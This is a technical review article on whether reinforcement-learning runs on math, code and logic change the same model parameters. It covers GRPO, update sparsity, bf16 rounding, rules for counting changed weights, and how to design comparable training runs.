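# Do math, code and logic reinforcement-learning runs change the same parameters? Measuring the overlap against chance

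## Sparse updates and the question of a shared subset

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on its own answers. The model attempts problems whose solutions a program can check, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Developers use it mainly for mathematics, programming and logic puzzles. In 2025, researchers compared models before and after reinforcement learning and found that most of the parameters (the numbers stored in a model) had not measurably changed. The parameters that a run does change form a subset of the model. If three separate runs start from the same model and train on one domain each (math, code and logic), their subsets may overlap a great deal or hardly at all, and a large overlap would be hard to interpret.

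A model's weights, or parameters, are numbers stored in large matrices. The network multiplies its input by these matrices, layer after layer, to produce a probability for each possible next word fragment. Most of the models in this literature have between 1.5 and 8 billion weights. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one moment of training. Each weight keeps its position from one checkpoint to the next, so subtracting one checkpoint from another shows how much each weight changed in between.

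Training usually starts with pretraining on a vast body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) often follows, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers from people or other models. Reinforcement learning comes last, and it requires a way to score the model's answers but no example answers.

### One training step

Many of the runs in question use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the article in which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, sets the algorithm out in full. For each problem the model writes a group of $G$ answers, and a checker gives each one a reward $r_i$. The algorithm then converts rewards into advantages:

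$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the model writes 16 answers to a problem and 4 are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that an answer counts as good only in comparison with the other answers to the same problem. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the rewards don't push the model in any direction.

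Next the algorithm adjusts the weights so that answers with positive advantage become more probable and the rest less so. Write $\rho_i$ for the probability of answer $i$ under the adjusted weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. GRPO maximises the group average of

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big)$$

minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. The clipping means that once a good answer has become more probable by the fraction $\epsilon$, raising it further earns nothing, which keeps a single step small. The gradient of this objective gives a direction and a strength for every weight in the model, and the optimiser moves the weights accordingly. Nothing in the procedure tells it to leave any weight alone.

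A single training step changes the model little, but a run consists of hundreds or thousands of steps. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) studied five training domains on a model with 4 billion weights. Each update used 2,048 answers (16 for each of 128 problems), and each single-domain run lasted 400 steps.

Math, code and logic runs can use the same training setup and differ only in their problems and checkers. For math, a program extracts the final answer and compares it with the known solution. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) documents that hand-written matching rules reject some correct answers, for example when the units differ. For code, the checker runs the submitted program against test cases, and in *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) the reward is 1 only if the program passes all of them. Logic is the most loosely defined of the three categories. The *Apriel-Reasoner* training set has 29 types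 of puzzle, among them Boolean expressions, Sudoku and Minesweeper, with checkers specific to each task. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) instead checks logic answers the same way as math answers, by extracting and matching them. Logic also overlaps with math, since one of the *Apriel-Reasoner* "logic" puzzles is the Game of 24, which is arithmetic.

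### How much of the model changes

The changed set of a run is the set of positions whose weights count as different afterwards. Its density is the share of all weights in the set, and update sparsity is one minus density. Suppose a model has ten weights. A math run changes the second, fifth and ninth, so its changed set is {2, 5, 9}, its density is 30% and its update sparsity is 70%. A code run from the same checkpoint changes the second, fifth, sixth and eighth, so its density is 40%. The two changed sets share positions 2 and 5. A changed set records only positions, so both sets would include position 5 even if the math run raised that weight and the code run lowered it.

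Sparsity here describes the update, and the trained model need not be sparse. The seven weights that the math run did not change are not zero, and the model still uses them. A sparse update can also change many weights. At 80% sparsity, a run on an 8-billion-weight model changes 1.6 billion of them.

The question arose from a finding by Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*. They compared each of ten publicly released models with the checkpoint from which its reinforcement learning began, treating two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, while the supervised fine-tuning stages they measured in the same way left only 6 to 15% unchanged.

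Six of those ten models learned from fixed collections of judged answers, through methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), rather than through RLVR, and the 96.0% comes from this group. The four that trained on their own freshly sampled answers ranged from 68.5% (DeepSeekMath 7B) to 86.0% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero, after some 8,000 steps). These four also differ from supervised fine-tuning, but by less than the headline range suggests.

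Mukherjee and colleagues also found that nearly every matrix in every layer had a similar share of the changes, apart from the small layer-normalization parameters, which barely moved. The updates were also close to full rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its rows, and a low-rank update is one that a handful of row patterns could reproduce. Across four models, the average update had 99.2 to 99.8% of the highest possible rank, which rules out a compact low-rank edit. This is little evidence about hidden organisation, though, because a large matrix with a few percent of its entries filled in at random is almost always full rank too.

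Their experiments suggest that sparsity depends more on the source of the training answers than on reinforcement learning as such. When they used ordinary supervised learning to fine-tune a 7-billion-weight math model on correct answers it had produced, 91.2% of the weights did not change. DPO on answers unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. Removing the penalty for drift made almost no difference (68.8% against 69.8%). Training duration has some effect, as sparsity fell gradually over one run and then levelled off near 80%.

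Later measurements found lower sparsity. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the fixed tolerance with a test that scales with the size of each weight, to suit the 16-bit format in which most open checkpoints are saved. They found that RLVR left about 36 to 92% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left 0.6 to 18.8%. Among the runs that started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, one on math left 53.8% unchanged, two on code left 45.5% and 52.5%, and two long runs on mixed subjects left less than 40%. Zhu and colleagues measured mostly different and newer models than Mukherjee and colleagues did, so an unknown part of the drop comes from the new test and the rest from the change of models.

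Other figures from 2026 fall inside that range. The runs in *To Mix or To Merge* changed roughly 30% of the weights in the layer examined. In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, 77.6% of the weights had barely changed after a code run, and 73.4% had barely changed after three more stages, the first on math.

So the contrast with supervised fine-tuning has held up, but the claim that reinforcement learning changes only a tiny subnetwork has not, at least for small models after long training. This matters when comparing runs, because two sets that each cover half of a model's parameters will share many positions by chance.

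### Three explanations of an overlap

Mukherjee and colleagues found that runs with different seeds, data or even algorithms updated more of the same weights than would be expected by chance. They took this as a sign that the pretrained model has a partly transferable structure. At least three things could explain such overlap between math, code and logic runs.

The most interesting one is common reasoning machinery. All three subjects require a model to keep track of intermediate results, check steps and abandon dead ends. If the same weights support these skills in every subject, training on any of the three should adjust them. Some behavioural evidence supports this. In *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (2026), training on math, science or code mostly helped the other two, and math and code updates pointed in slightly more similar directions than any pair involving instruction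 following or tool use. But gains across subjects are not limited to reasoning runs. In *To Mix or To Merge*, a code run raised the model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 56.0 to 61.6, while an instruction-following run raised it to 67.8.

A second possibility, which Zhu and colleagues argue for, is that the overlap comes from the starting model and nearly any training of this type would reveal it. They compared five runs from the same 1.5-billion-weight checkpoint, with different data and algorithms, and found the changes concentrated in the same rows and columns of the matrices.

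Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, offer a mechanism. For each weight they compute a quantity $F_i$, the diagonal Fisher information, which measures how strongly a nudge to that weight would alter the probabilities of the model's own answers. They then prove that the expected gradient $g_i$ on the weight obeys

$$|g_i| \le C\sqrt{F_i}$$

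where $C$ depends on the reward but is the same for every weight. A weight to which the model's answers are insensitive cannot receive a large expected push, whatever the reward. In a test on a 1.7-billion-weight model, the 1% of weights with the highest $F_i$ before training contained 47.4% of the weights with the largest gradients, where a random 1% would contain 1%. The bound covers a single step, however, and $F_i$ is an average over a particular set of prompts. The test used math prompts. Code prompts might rank the weights differently, and then some of the subject would come back in.

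The overlap may be an artefact of measurement. Training keeps a more precise copy of the weights than the one developers release, and rounding can hide small changes. In one GRPO run in *SparseRL-Sync* (2026), almost every weight changed at each update in the 32-bit copy, while fewer than 1% did in the 16-bit copy. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) attributes this to the low learning rates that reinforcement learning needs for stability. If rounding hides changes to the same weights every time, two runs will appear to change the same subset of the model only because those are the weights where changes survive rounding.

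This explanation overlaps with the previous one, because the starting checkpoint determines which weights are small enough to show a small change. Zhu and colleagues hold both views, calling sparsity a "superficial artifact" while maintaining that rounding alone cannot account for it.

All three explanations predict more overlap than random selection would produce, so finding more does not favour any of them. The excess can arise even if math and code have no effect on which weights change. Suppose only 500 of a model's 1,000 weights can visibly change, and two unrelated runs each change 100 of those 500 at random. On average, 20 weights will change in both runs. Someone who assumed that all 1,000 could change would expect 10, and would report twice the chance level.

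In the layer examined in *To Mix or To Merge*, the math and code runs both changed about 47% of the weights that either changed, compared with 18% for random sets of the same density. The figure for math and instruction following was the same, so the overlap between math and code is not by itself good evidence for shared reasoning machinery.

Telling these explanations apart requires comparisons for which they predict different results. If the overlap comes from shared reasoning machinery, math, code and logic runs should overlap more with one another than with a run on a task that requires little reasoning. If it comes from the starting model, the run on that other task should overlap with them about as much. If it is a measurement artefact, it should shrink or vanish once the comparison allows for the size of the weights and the format that stores them. The published comparisons so far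 pair math with code, and none seems to include a run on logic alone, so any claim about logic has to be inferred from math and code.

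## Choosing runs that can be compared

Ideally, the runs would differ only in the subject of their training problems. Any other difference can affect how many weights a run changes, or which ones, and an analyst could mistake that effect for an effect of subject.

### What has to match

All the runs must start from the same checkpoint, because the changed set consists of the parameters that differ from that checkpoint. It isn't enough for the starting models to behave alike. Zhu and colleagues rearranged the weights in some layers of a 4-billion-weight model without changing its outputs, and then trained it. The overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance in those layers but stayed high in the untouched ones. If supervised fine-tuning came before reinforcement learning, the starting point should be the fine-tuned checkpoint, because fine-tuning alone changes most of the weights.

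The runs should also use the same algorithm. Mukherjee and colleagues started from the same 7-billion-weight model and compared a DPO run with a run of PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that also rewards intermediate steps. The DPO run changed 12.9% of the weights and the PRIME run changed 23.0%, although the data and seed also differed. A gap like this limits the possible overlap. Even if the PRIME run had changed every weight that the DPO run did, the weights changed by both would make up only 56% of those changed by either.

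The learning rate sets the size of each step. When Zhu and colleagues raised it, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared, so two runs with different learning rates can differ greatly in the share of weights they change, regardless of subject. The optimiser probably matters too. Most of these runs use Adam or a close variant, which scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so even a weight with small gradients can move. Another optimiser would spread the movement differently across the weights, but no one seems to have published an experiment that isolates its effect on which weights change.

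The effect of training length is better documented. Mukherjee and colleagues tracked the weights in the PRIME run whose sparsity fell and then levelled off near 80%. By the end, about 20% of the weights had changed, 72% had never moved, and 8% had moved but their updates had cancelled out. A weight can therefore leave the changed set as well as join it. A few hundred extra updates can noticeably raise the density early in such a run, but they matter less on the plateau.

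Other runs may take longer to plateau. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's updates stayed sparse over more than 20 times as many steps as the PRIME run, but it is a far larger model, and Mukherjee and colleagues observe that larger models within a family tend to have sparser updates. Zhu and colleagues found that density was still growing between steps 240 and 1,200 in a 1.5-billion-weight model. It is safest to give every run the same number of updates.

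The analyst has to count updates rather than steps, because the number of updates per step varies between runs. In their own runs, Zhu and colleagues made four updates per step, so 320 steps came to 1,280 updates. In *To Mix or To Merge*, 400 steps came to 400 updates.

### A minimum set of runs

Seven runs, which form 21 pairs, are enough for a basic comparison: two each on math, code and logic, with different random seeds, and one on a task that requires little reasoning. The seed determines the order of the problems and the random choices the model makes when it writes answers.

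| Pair | Number of pairs | What the overlap tells the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject, different seeds | 3 | How closely two runs agree when the subject stays the same |
| Math and code | 4 | Whether the new runs reproduce the published math-code overlap |
| Math and logic | 4 | Whether deduction without calculation changes the same weights as math |
| Code and logic | 4 | Whether any agreement with logic extends beyond math |
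| Control and any other run | 6 | How much overlap arises when only one of the runs trains on reasoning problems |

Suppose pairs of runs on the same subject overlap by 0.60, pairs on different reasoning subjects by 0.50, and pairs with the control by 0.49. Subject would then have some influence on which weights change, but math and code runs would overlap hardly more with each other than with the control.

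The second seed is necessary because two runs on the same subject do not agree completely. In the only seed-to-seed comparison that Mukherjee and colleagues report, which used DPO, each run changed only about 60% of the weights that the other changed. The overlap between two runs on the same subject is the practical ceiling for the overlap between runs on different subjects. That ceiling will be too high if both seeds train on the same problems, because a math run and a code run never share problems. Giving the second math run a fresh sample of math problems avoids this.

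Two seeds per domain give only one same-subject pair, which can't show how much the overlap varies between pairs. Four seeds would give six pairs. Zhang and colleagues trained with four seeds from Qwen3-1.7B-Base and evaluated every model after 1,000 updates. The obstacle is compute. In *To Mix or To Merge*, the math run took 4,782 GPU hours, the code run 6,404 and the instruction-following run 1,180. At those rates, even two math runs, two code runs and an instruction-following control would take about 23,600 GPU hours, not counting any logic runs.

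Instruction following is a convenient control because a program can check it, for example by looking for a required keyword or counting words. It still involves reasoning, since the model thinks before answering, and the instruction-following run in *To Mix or To Merge* improved the model's math scores. Creative writing would be further from math, but it needs a judge instead of a program to score it, so the type of reward would change along with the task.

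### When to stop each run

Instead of stopping all runs after the same number of updates, an analyst could take the checkpoint from each run that scores best on held-out problems in its own subject. This is reasonable for comparing the best available specialists. For comparing sets of changed parameters, however, it reintroduces differences in training length, and therefore in density. Because the scores are noisy, the choice of checkpoint also depends partly on luck, and the best checkpoints from two seeds might be hundreds of updates apart.

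Runs with the same number of updates can still differ in how much they learn. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained models separately on math, code and puzzles. One of their puzzle datasets was Knights and Knaves, in which the solver must work out which characters always lie and which always tell the truth. After training on it, their instruction-tuned model solved 99.14% of the test puzzles. Their runs used five answers per puzzle. If the model were equally accurate on every puzzle, all five answers would be right about 96% of the time, and GRPO would learn nothing from those puzzles. Most late updates in such a run would draw on very few puzzles, while a code run at the same point might still be learning from most of its problems.

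A sensible compromise is to fix the number of updates in advance for the main comparison, save checkpoints during training, and record the density and held-out score at each one. The analyst can then repeat the comparison with the best checkpoints. If math and code overlap more than math and the control under only one of the two stopping rules, the result depends on training length.

### Shared content and shared format

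The subjects also overlap in content. Many programming problems are problems in combinatorics or number theory, and some logic puzzles are arithmetic. In Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Li and colleagues classify it as math, while *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) classifies it as a logic puzzle. A "logic" run on Countdown would probably overlap with a math run because both involve calculation. Knights and Knaves is a better choice because it involves almost no arithmetic.

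Removing duplicate problems only partly separates math and code training sets. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026), a study of which problems reinforcement learning teaches models to solve, dropped every test problem whose wording matched one in the training sets. The same filter would catch a problem that appears in both a math set and a code set, but it would miss a math problem and a programming problem that need the same method.

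Format is easier to overlook. Li and colleagues used one prompt template for all their runs, which required the model to put its reasoning and its answer inside separate tags. Their base model, without instruction tuning, solved 0.27% of a set of logic-grid puzzles before reinforcement learning. After training on code alone, it solved 31.24%, almost the same as the instruction-tuned version before reinforcement learning (31.50%). Its score on Knights and Knaves fell after the same code training, so the model probably learned the expected answer format more than it learned logic.

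If every run trains the model to use the same answer format, some of the shared parameter changes may come from learning that format. Starting from an instruction-tuned checkpoint reduces this problem. A control run with the same template also helps, because its changes will include those from learning the format.

### Where the runs can come from

Using public checkpoints avoids the need to train new models. Several teams have applied reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model already trained on a larger model's worked answers. The densities below follow from Zhu and colleagues' measurements.

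| Checkpoint | Training data | Algorithm | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | Math | GRPO | 46.2% |
| DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview | Code | GRPO | 54.5% |
| Archer-Code-1.5B | Code | GRPO | 47.5% |
| ProRL | Mixed | GRPO | 61.6% |
| ProRL v2 | Mixed | REINFORCE++ | 63.7% |

These runs share a starting point, but little else is controlled. The two code runs differ in density by 7 points, while DeepScaleR and Archer-Code, which were trained on different subjects, differ by 1.3 points. Differences between the teams' recipes may therefore affect density at least as much as subject does. The two code checkpoints can serve as a rough same-subject pair, but there is only one math run and no non-reasoning control. The ProRL data include logic puzzles along with math, coding, science and instruction following, and the puzzles' effect can't be separated from that of the other data by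 examining the final weights.

Public checkpoints may also be related to one another. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* used the same starting model and treated runs as independent only if they came from different "families". It excluded the JustRL run and two models distilled from it, because distilled models inherit their teacher's behaviour. The two ProRL checkpoints need the same check before they are counted as separate evidence, since the second may be a continuation of the first.

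The best-controlled source is *To Mix or To Merge*. Its five runs started from the same checkpoint, Qwen3-4B-Base fine-tuned on about 14 million examples. Every run used GRPO with the Adam optimiser and a constant learning rate of 0.000002. The runs covered math, code, science, instruction following and tool use, so a control is available. However, the paper has no logic run and reports no second seed. Without a second seed, we can't tell whether its math-code overlap of about 0.47 is close to the ceiling or well below it.

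Li and colleagues come closest to the right set of subjects. They ran GRPO on both the base and the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B. For math, they used 10,000 problems from DeepScaleR and 10,000 from Countdown. For code, they used 12,000 programming problems. For logic, they used 5,400 Knights and Knaves puzzles and 2,400 logic grids from Logic Puzzle Baron. Every run used a learning rate of 0.000001.

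Other settings varied by subject. Each math step used 256 problems with eight answers each, or 2,048 answers, while each code or puzzle step used 128 problems with five answers each, or 640. The runs were set to make 12 passes through the data for math, 15 for code and 25 for puzzles. If they went to full length, they took roughly 470 steps for a single math dataset, 1,400 for code and 1,050 for Knights and Knaves.

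The rewards also differed. Most were all-or-nothing, but on the logic grids the model got partial credit for each correct cell, because training collapsed when it had to complete the whole grid to earn a reward. The grids came without solutions, so Li and colleagues treated DeepSeek-R1's answers as correct.

These differences would complicate a comparison of the sets of changed parameters. Li and colleagues did not attempt one and report only test scores. Their paper links to a code repository but does not appear to offer the trained checkpoints, and it is unclear whether anyone can obtain them. For now, the study is more useful for its training procedure than as a source of weights. Repeating it with equal batch sizes and numbers of updates, a second seed for each run, and a control would produce the full set of runs needed.

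### The missing logic measurement

No published work appears to compare the weights changed by a logic-only run with those changed by a math or code run, although logic-only training is not rare. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) describes a 7-billion-weight model that received both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on puzzles alone. The share of problems it could solve at least once in 32 attempts on a hard mathematics test rose from 16% to 36%. The paper also cites two earlier puzzle-only projects, Logic-RL and LogicPuzzleRL. All of this work measures what the models can do without identifying which weights changed.

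Existing puzzle runs are also hard to combine. *Shrinking the Variance* uses a different starting model for each type of puzzle: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for Knights and Knaves, Qwen2.5-3B for Countdown and Ministral-8B-Instruct for mazes. The parameters changed in these runs therefore can't be compared position by position.

One new run could fill much of the gap. If someone trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on Knights and Knaves, they could immediately compare the result with DeepScaleR and the two code checkpoints, although the recipes would still differ. A logic run from the fine-tuned checkpoint in *To Mix or To Merge*, with the same settings and 400 updates, would be better because it would allow the first controlled comparison of math, code and logic, with instruction following as the control.

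## Deciding which weights count as changed

Before comparing runs, the analyst needs a rule for when a weight counts as different from its starting value. Two groups applied different rules to the same pair of trained models, and one found about twice as many changed weights as the other. Most of the difficulty in choosing a rule comes from the number format in which developers save the weights.

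### How bf16 stores a weight

Bfloat16 (bf16), the usual format for open checkpoints, gives each number 16 bits: one for the sign, eight for an exponent $e$ and seven for a fraction $f$, a whole number from 0 to 127. The stored value is

$$\pm\left(1+\frac{f}{128}\right)\times 2^{e}$$

A weight of 0.02 lies between $2^{-6}$ (0.015625) and $2^{-5}$ (0.03125). bf16 has 128 evenly spaced values from each power of two to the next, so the values in this range are 0.000122 apart. The closest to 0.02 is 0.0200195, and the stored weight can't take any value between that and its neighbours, 0.0198975 and 0.0201416.

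This gap is the spacing, also called the unit in the last place (ULP). Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, give it as

$$u(w) = 2^{\lfloor \log_2 |w| \rfloor - 7}$$

The spacing between representable values doubles at every power of two, so it is always between 1/256 and 1/128 of the weight's size. For a weight of 0.001, the spacing is 0.0000076.

The more precise copy of the weights, called the master weights, is usually in float32, a 32-bit format whose spacing is 65,536 times smaller than bf16's. The optimiser adds each step to the master weight, and the software then rounds the result to the nearest bf16 number. The model uses the rounded weights to write its next answers. A step too small to change the rounded weight still counts towards later changes, because the master weight retains it.

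The starting checkpoint is normally already in bf16, so every master weight begins exactly on a bf16 number, as Gao and Gao point out. A weight has to move half the spacing $u$ between adjacent bf16 numbers before it rounds to a different one. If every step moves it by $s$ in the same direction, that takes about $u/(2s)$ steps.

A common learning rate in these runs is 0.000001. Adam scales updates so that a weight rarely moves by much more than the learning rate in one step. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* puts the worst case at ten times the learning rate. The table below assumes float32 master weights and steps of exactly 0.000001, all in one direction. Its last column applies Mukherjee and colleagues' rule, which counts a weight as changed only if the stored values differ by more than 0.00001.

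| Starting weight | Spacing | Steps until the stored value changes | Steps until the change exceeds 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00000048 | 0.2 | 9.8 |
| 0.001 | 0.0000076 | 3.8 | 11.4 |
| 0.005 | 0.000031 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.02 | 0.000122 | 61 | 61 |
| 0.1 | 0.00049 | 244 | 244 |
| 1.5 | 0.0078 | 3,906 | 3,906 |

A weight of 0.02 needs about 61 net steps before its stored value changes, while a weight of 0.001 needs about 4. Small weights are therefore the first to count as changed in every run, whether it trains on math, code or logic, and this raises the overlap between any two runs.

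The last row may also explain why layer-normalization parameters hardly ever change. They are often close to 1, and at that magnitude a few hundred updates of this size can't change the stored value.

Real weights don't move steadily in one direction. If each step were equally likely to go up or down, the typical distance travelled would grow only with the square root of the number of steps. A weight of 0.02 would need roughly 3,700 steps to change, and a weight of 0.001 would need about 15. Real runs fall between steady movement and this random movement. Gao and Gao estimate from the average speed of the weights in Qwen3-1.7B that a weight crosses a rounding boundary every 50 to 200 steps at this learning rate.

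### Four rules for a changed weight

Write $w_0$ for a weight's value in the starting checkpoint and $w_T$ for its value after the run. Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as changed if

$$|w_T - w_0| > 0.00001$$

The threshold comes from PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, which has the same default tolerance for checking gradients. This absolute rule works well for weights above about 0.002, where neighbouring bf16 numbers are more than 0.00001 apart, so any change in the stored value counts. Below that size, the rule can miss real changes. A weight of 0.001 that moves to the next bf16 number changes by only 0.0000076, so it counts as unchanged. A weight of 0.0001 has to move 21 spacings before it counts as changed.

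In a more extreme example from Zhu and colleagues, the absolute rule counts 0.000001 and 0.000002 as equal, although one is twice the other. They also describe the opposite error, where the rule counts 1024.001 and 1024.002 as different although both round to 1024 in bf16. This second error can only happen with float32 files, since bf16 can't represent either number. When both checkpoints are in bf16, the absolute rule can miss changes but won't count identical weights as changed.

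The results also depend heavily on the tolerance. When Mukherjee and colleagues compared two trained versions of one model, 90.5% of the weights were equal at a tolerance of 0.00001, and all were equal at 0.0001. But at the looser tolerance, any weight smaller than about 0.016 in magnitude could differ by the gap between neighboring representable values and still count as equal.

Zhu and colleagues scale the threshold to the weight instead. A weight counts as changed if

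$$|w_T - w_0| > 0.001 \times \max(|w_T|, |w_0|)$$

Two different bf16 numbers differ by at least 1/256, or 0.39%, of the larger one. For ordinary bf16 numbers, a threshold of 0.1% is therefore equivalent to checking whether the two stored values are identical bit for bit. The rule misses any movement too small to change the rounded value. The master copy of a 0.02 weight could move by 60 steps without entering the changed set, and two more steps would put it in. The rule also doesn't distinguish a weight that moved one spacing from a weight that moved fifty.

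This rule is reliable only on bf16 values. If the analyst applies it directly to float32 files, the 0.02 weight counts as changed after about 20 steps instead of 61. The safe procedure is to convert both files to bf16 and then test for exact equality.

A third option is to compare the master weights themselves and count any difference:

$$\theta_T \neq \theta_0 \quad \text{in float32}$$

Comparing the master weights avoids bf16 rounding but counts almost every weight as changed. In one GRPO run in *SparseRL-Sync*, only 0.54% of the master weights stayed the same after an update. If two runs each change more than 99% of the weights, their changed sets will be nearly identical whatever subjects they train on.

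The master weights can also misrepresent the trained model. They receive the updates, but the rounded copy generates the answers. Gao and Gao found that the saved float32 version could score 12 to 50 points lower than its bf16 copy. The bitwise comparison at least describes the model that generated the answers during training, and a weight whose bf16 value is unchanged does not change that model's calculations.

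The fourth rule ranks all $P$ weights by the size of their change and keeps a fixed share, say the top $q$ percent:

$$|w_T - w_0| \ \text{is among the}\ \lfloor qP/100 \rfloor \ \text{largest}$$

Zhang and colleagues use this method to rank weights by gradient and by Fisher information, and other studies apply it to whole neurons. Its main advantage is that every run has the same density, so a longer run doesn't get a larger changed set. But it selects the same number of weights even when most of the changes are negligible, and the choice of $q$ is arbitrary.

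Ranking also works poorly on bf16 files. Suppose the master copies of the 0.02 weight and the 0.001 weight both move by 60 steps. The larger weight's stored value doesn't change, while the smaller weight's changes by 0.000061. After two more steps, the larger weight's stored value changes by 0.000122, so it appears to have moved twice as far as the smaller one. Many weights of similar size will also tie because their stored values have moved by exactly one spacing. Ranking the master weights avoids both problems, but developers often don't publish them.

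For existing checkpoints, bitwise comparison in bf16 is the best main rule, and the absolute rule is a useful second measurement for comparing results with older papers. Anyone training new runs should also save the master weights to rank the changes at several values of $q$.

The rounding method also affects which weights appear changed. Gao and Gao recommend choosing between the two neighbouring bf16 numbers at random, with the nearer one more likely. In their experiments, combining this with calculating the training loss on the same rounded copy raised accuracy by an average of 6.1 points over 25 matched pairs of runs. But random rounding would add noise to the set of changed weights. A 0.02 weight that had moved by 6 steps would have about a 5% chance of appearing changed, and saving the same master weights twice would give two different sets.

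### What the rules do to published figures

Zhu and colleagues' sparsity figures come from the relative rule. In most of the larger models they measured, a smaller share of weights changed than in the 1.5-billion-weight ones. A math run from Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO left 79.9% of weights unchanged, and one with a variant called DAPO left 79.7%. The unchanged share was 68.3% for a 14-billion-weight model and 91.7% for a 30-billion-weight model. The small checkpoints with the most public runs to compare are therefore also among those with the largest shares of changed weights.

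*Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies why separately trained RLVR models are hard to merge. It remeasures two of the small models, DeepScaleR and DeepCoder, with the absolute rule.

| Model | Unchanged, relative rule (Zhu and colleagues) | Unchanged, absolute rule (Wu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (math) | 53.8% | 77.4% |
| DeepCoder (code) | 45.5% | 70.3% |

Under the absolute rule, both densities fall by about half, to 22.6% for DeepScaleR and 29.7% for DeepCoder. Differences between rules could therefore explain much of the gap between the early and later sparsity figures.

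However, the rules may not account for all of the difference between these two sets of measurements. On bf16 files, they can give different results only for weights below roughly 0.002 in magnitude. For the rules alone to explain the DeepScaleR gap, nearly a quarter of the model's weights would have to be that small and have changed by less than 0.00001. If the weights followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, only about 8% would be small enough. The two groups may also have used files in different formats or counted different parts of the model. Recomputing both figures from the same files would show how much of the gap comes from the rules.

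Wu and colleagues' measurements also make the difference between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning less clear. One fine-tuning run on math left 60.4% of the weights in the 1.5-billion-weight model unchanged, while another left only 12.1%. One reinforcement learning run on a 7-billion-weight math model left 46.5% unchanged. The models differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the training method alone clearly doesn't determine what share of the weights changes.

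The figures near 99% in some papers are the share of weights left unchanged by a single update, not by a whole run. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity* compared the bf16 weights before and after each update in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. On average, about 99% were identical after one update, and more than 98% were still identical after eight. Gao and Gao found that each update changed 0.4 to 0.5% of the weights in Qwen3-1.7B.

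Over a whole run, the same weights seem to change repeatedly. If each update changed a random 0.5% of the weights, about 87% would have changed at least once after 400 updates. The 400-update runs in *To Mix or To Merge* changed roughly 30% in the layer examined, even though their learning rate was twice Gao and Gao's. Some of the rest may have changed and then returned to their starting values. But rounding should also cause repeated changes, since small weights cross a rounding boundary after only a few steps and can soon cross another.

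### Whether the sparsity is an artefact

Strong evidence indicates that rounding causes the sparsity. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity*, about 99% of the weights received a non-zero gradient at each step, but about 99% of the stored values didn't change. Gao and Gao predicted from the sizes of the weights and of Adam's steps that 0.3 to 0.7% of the bf16 weights should change per update, and they measured 0.4 to 0.5%.

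As expected, more weights also count as changed in a more precise number format. In *SparseRL-Sync*, 2.4% of the weights changed per update in fp16, which has ten fraction bits, compared with less than 1% in bf16, which has seven.

In *RL's Razor*, a study of why reinforcement learning erases fewer old skills than supervised fine-tuning, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained models in both bf16 and float32. The float32 models performed identically to the bf16 models "but without any sparsity in their weight updates". Zhu and colleagues understate this result when they cite it as showing that sparsity mostly vanishes in float32. Shenfeld and colleagues give no sparsity figures, and their result is less surprising than it sounds, because float32 is so precise that almost any non-zero step changes the stored value. The experiment shows that the weights that looked unchanged in bf16 were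 receiving updates, but some weights could still have received much larger updates than others.

It also matters whether Shenfeld and colleagues kept float32 master weights in their bf16 runs. They describe small updates as having no effect, which suggests that they did not. In that case, a weight would have to move at least half the gap between adjacent bf16 values in a single step, because smaller updates would be lost instead of accumulating across steps. With steps of 0.000001, only weights below about 0.0005 could change.

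Zhu and colleagues tested the rounding explanation by raising the learning rate. If the missing changes were too small to survive rounding, larger steps should reveal them. Most of the sparsity disappeared, but they don't report the resulting densities. A higher learning rate also alters the training itself, and in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity*, rates above about 0.000005 made GRPO runs unstable. The test shows that the unchanged weights can move, but not how far they moved in the original run.

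Together, these results undermine Mukherjee and colleagues' claim that 72% of the weights in their PRIME run never moved. Most of those weights probably did move. The paper's rule treated a weight whose updates stayed below the threshold the same as one that received no update.

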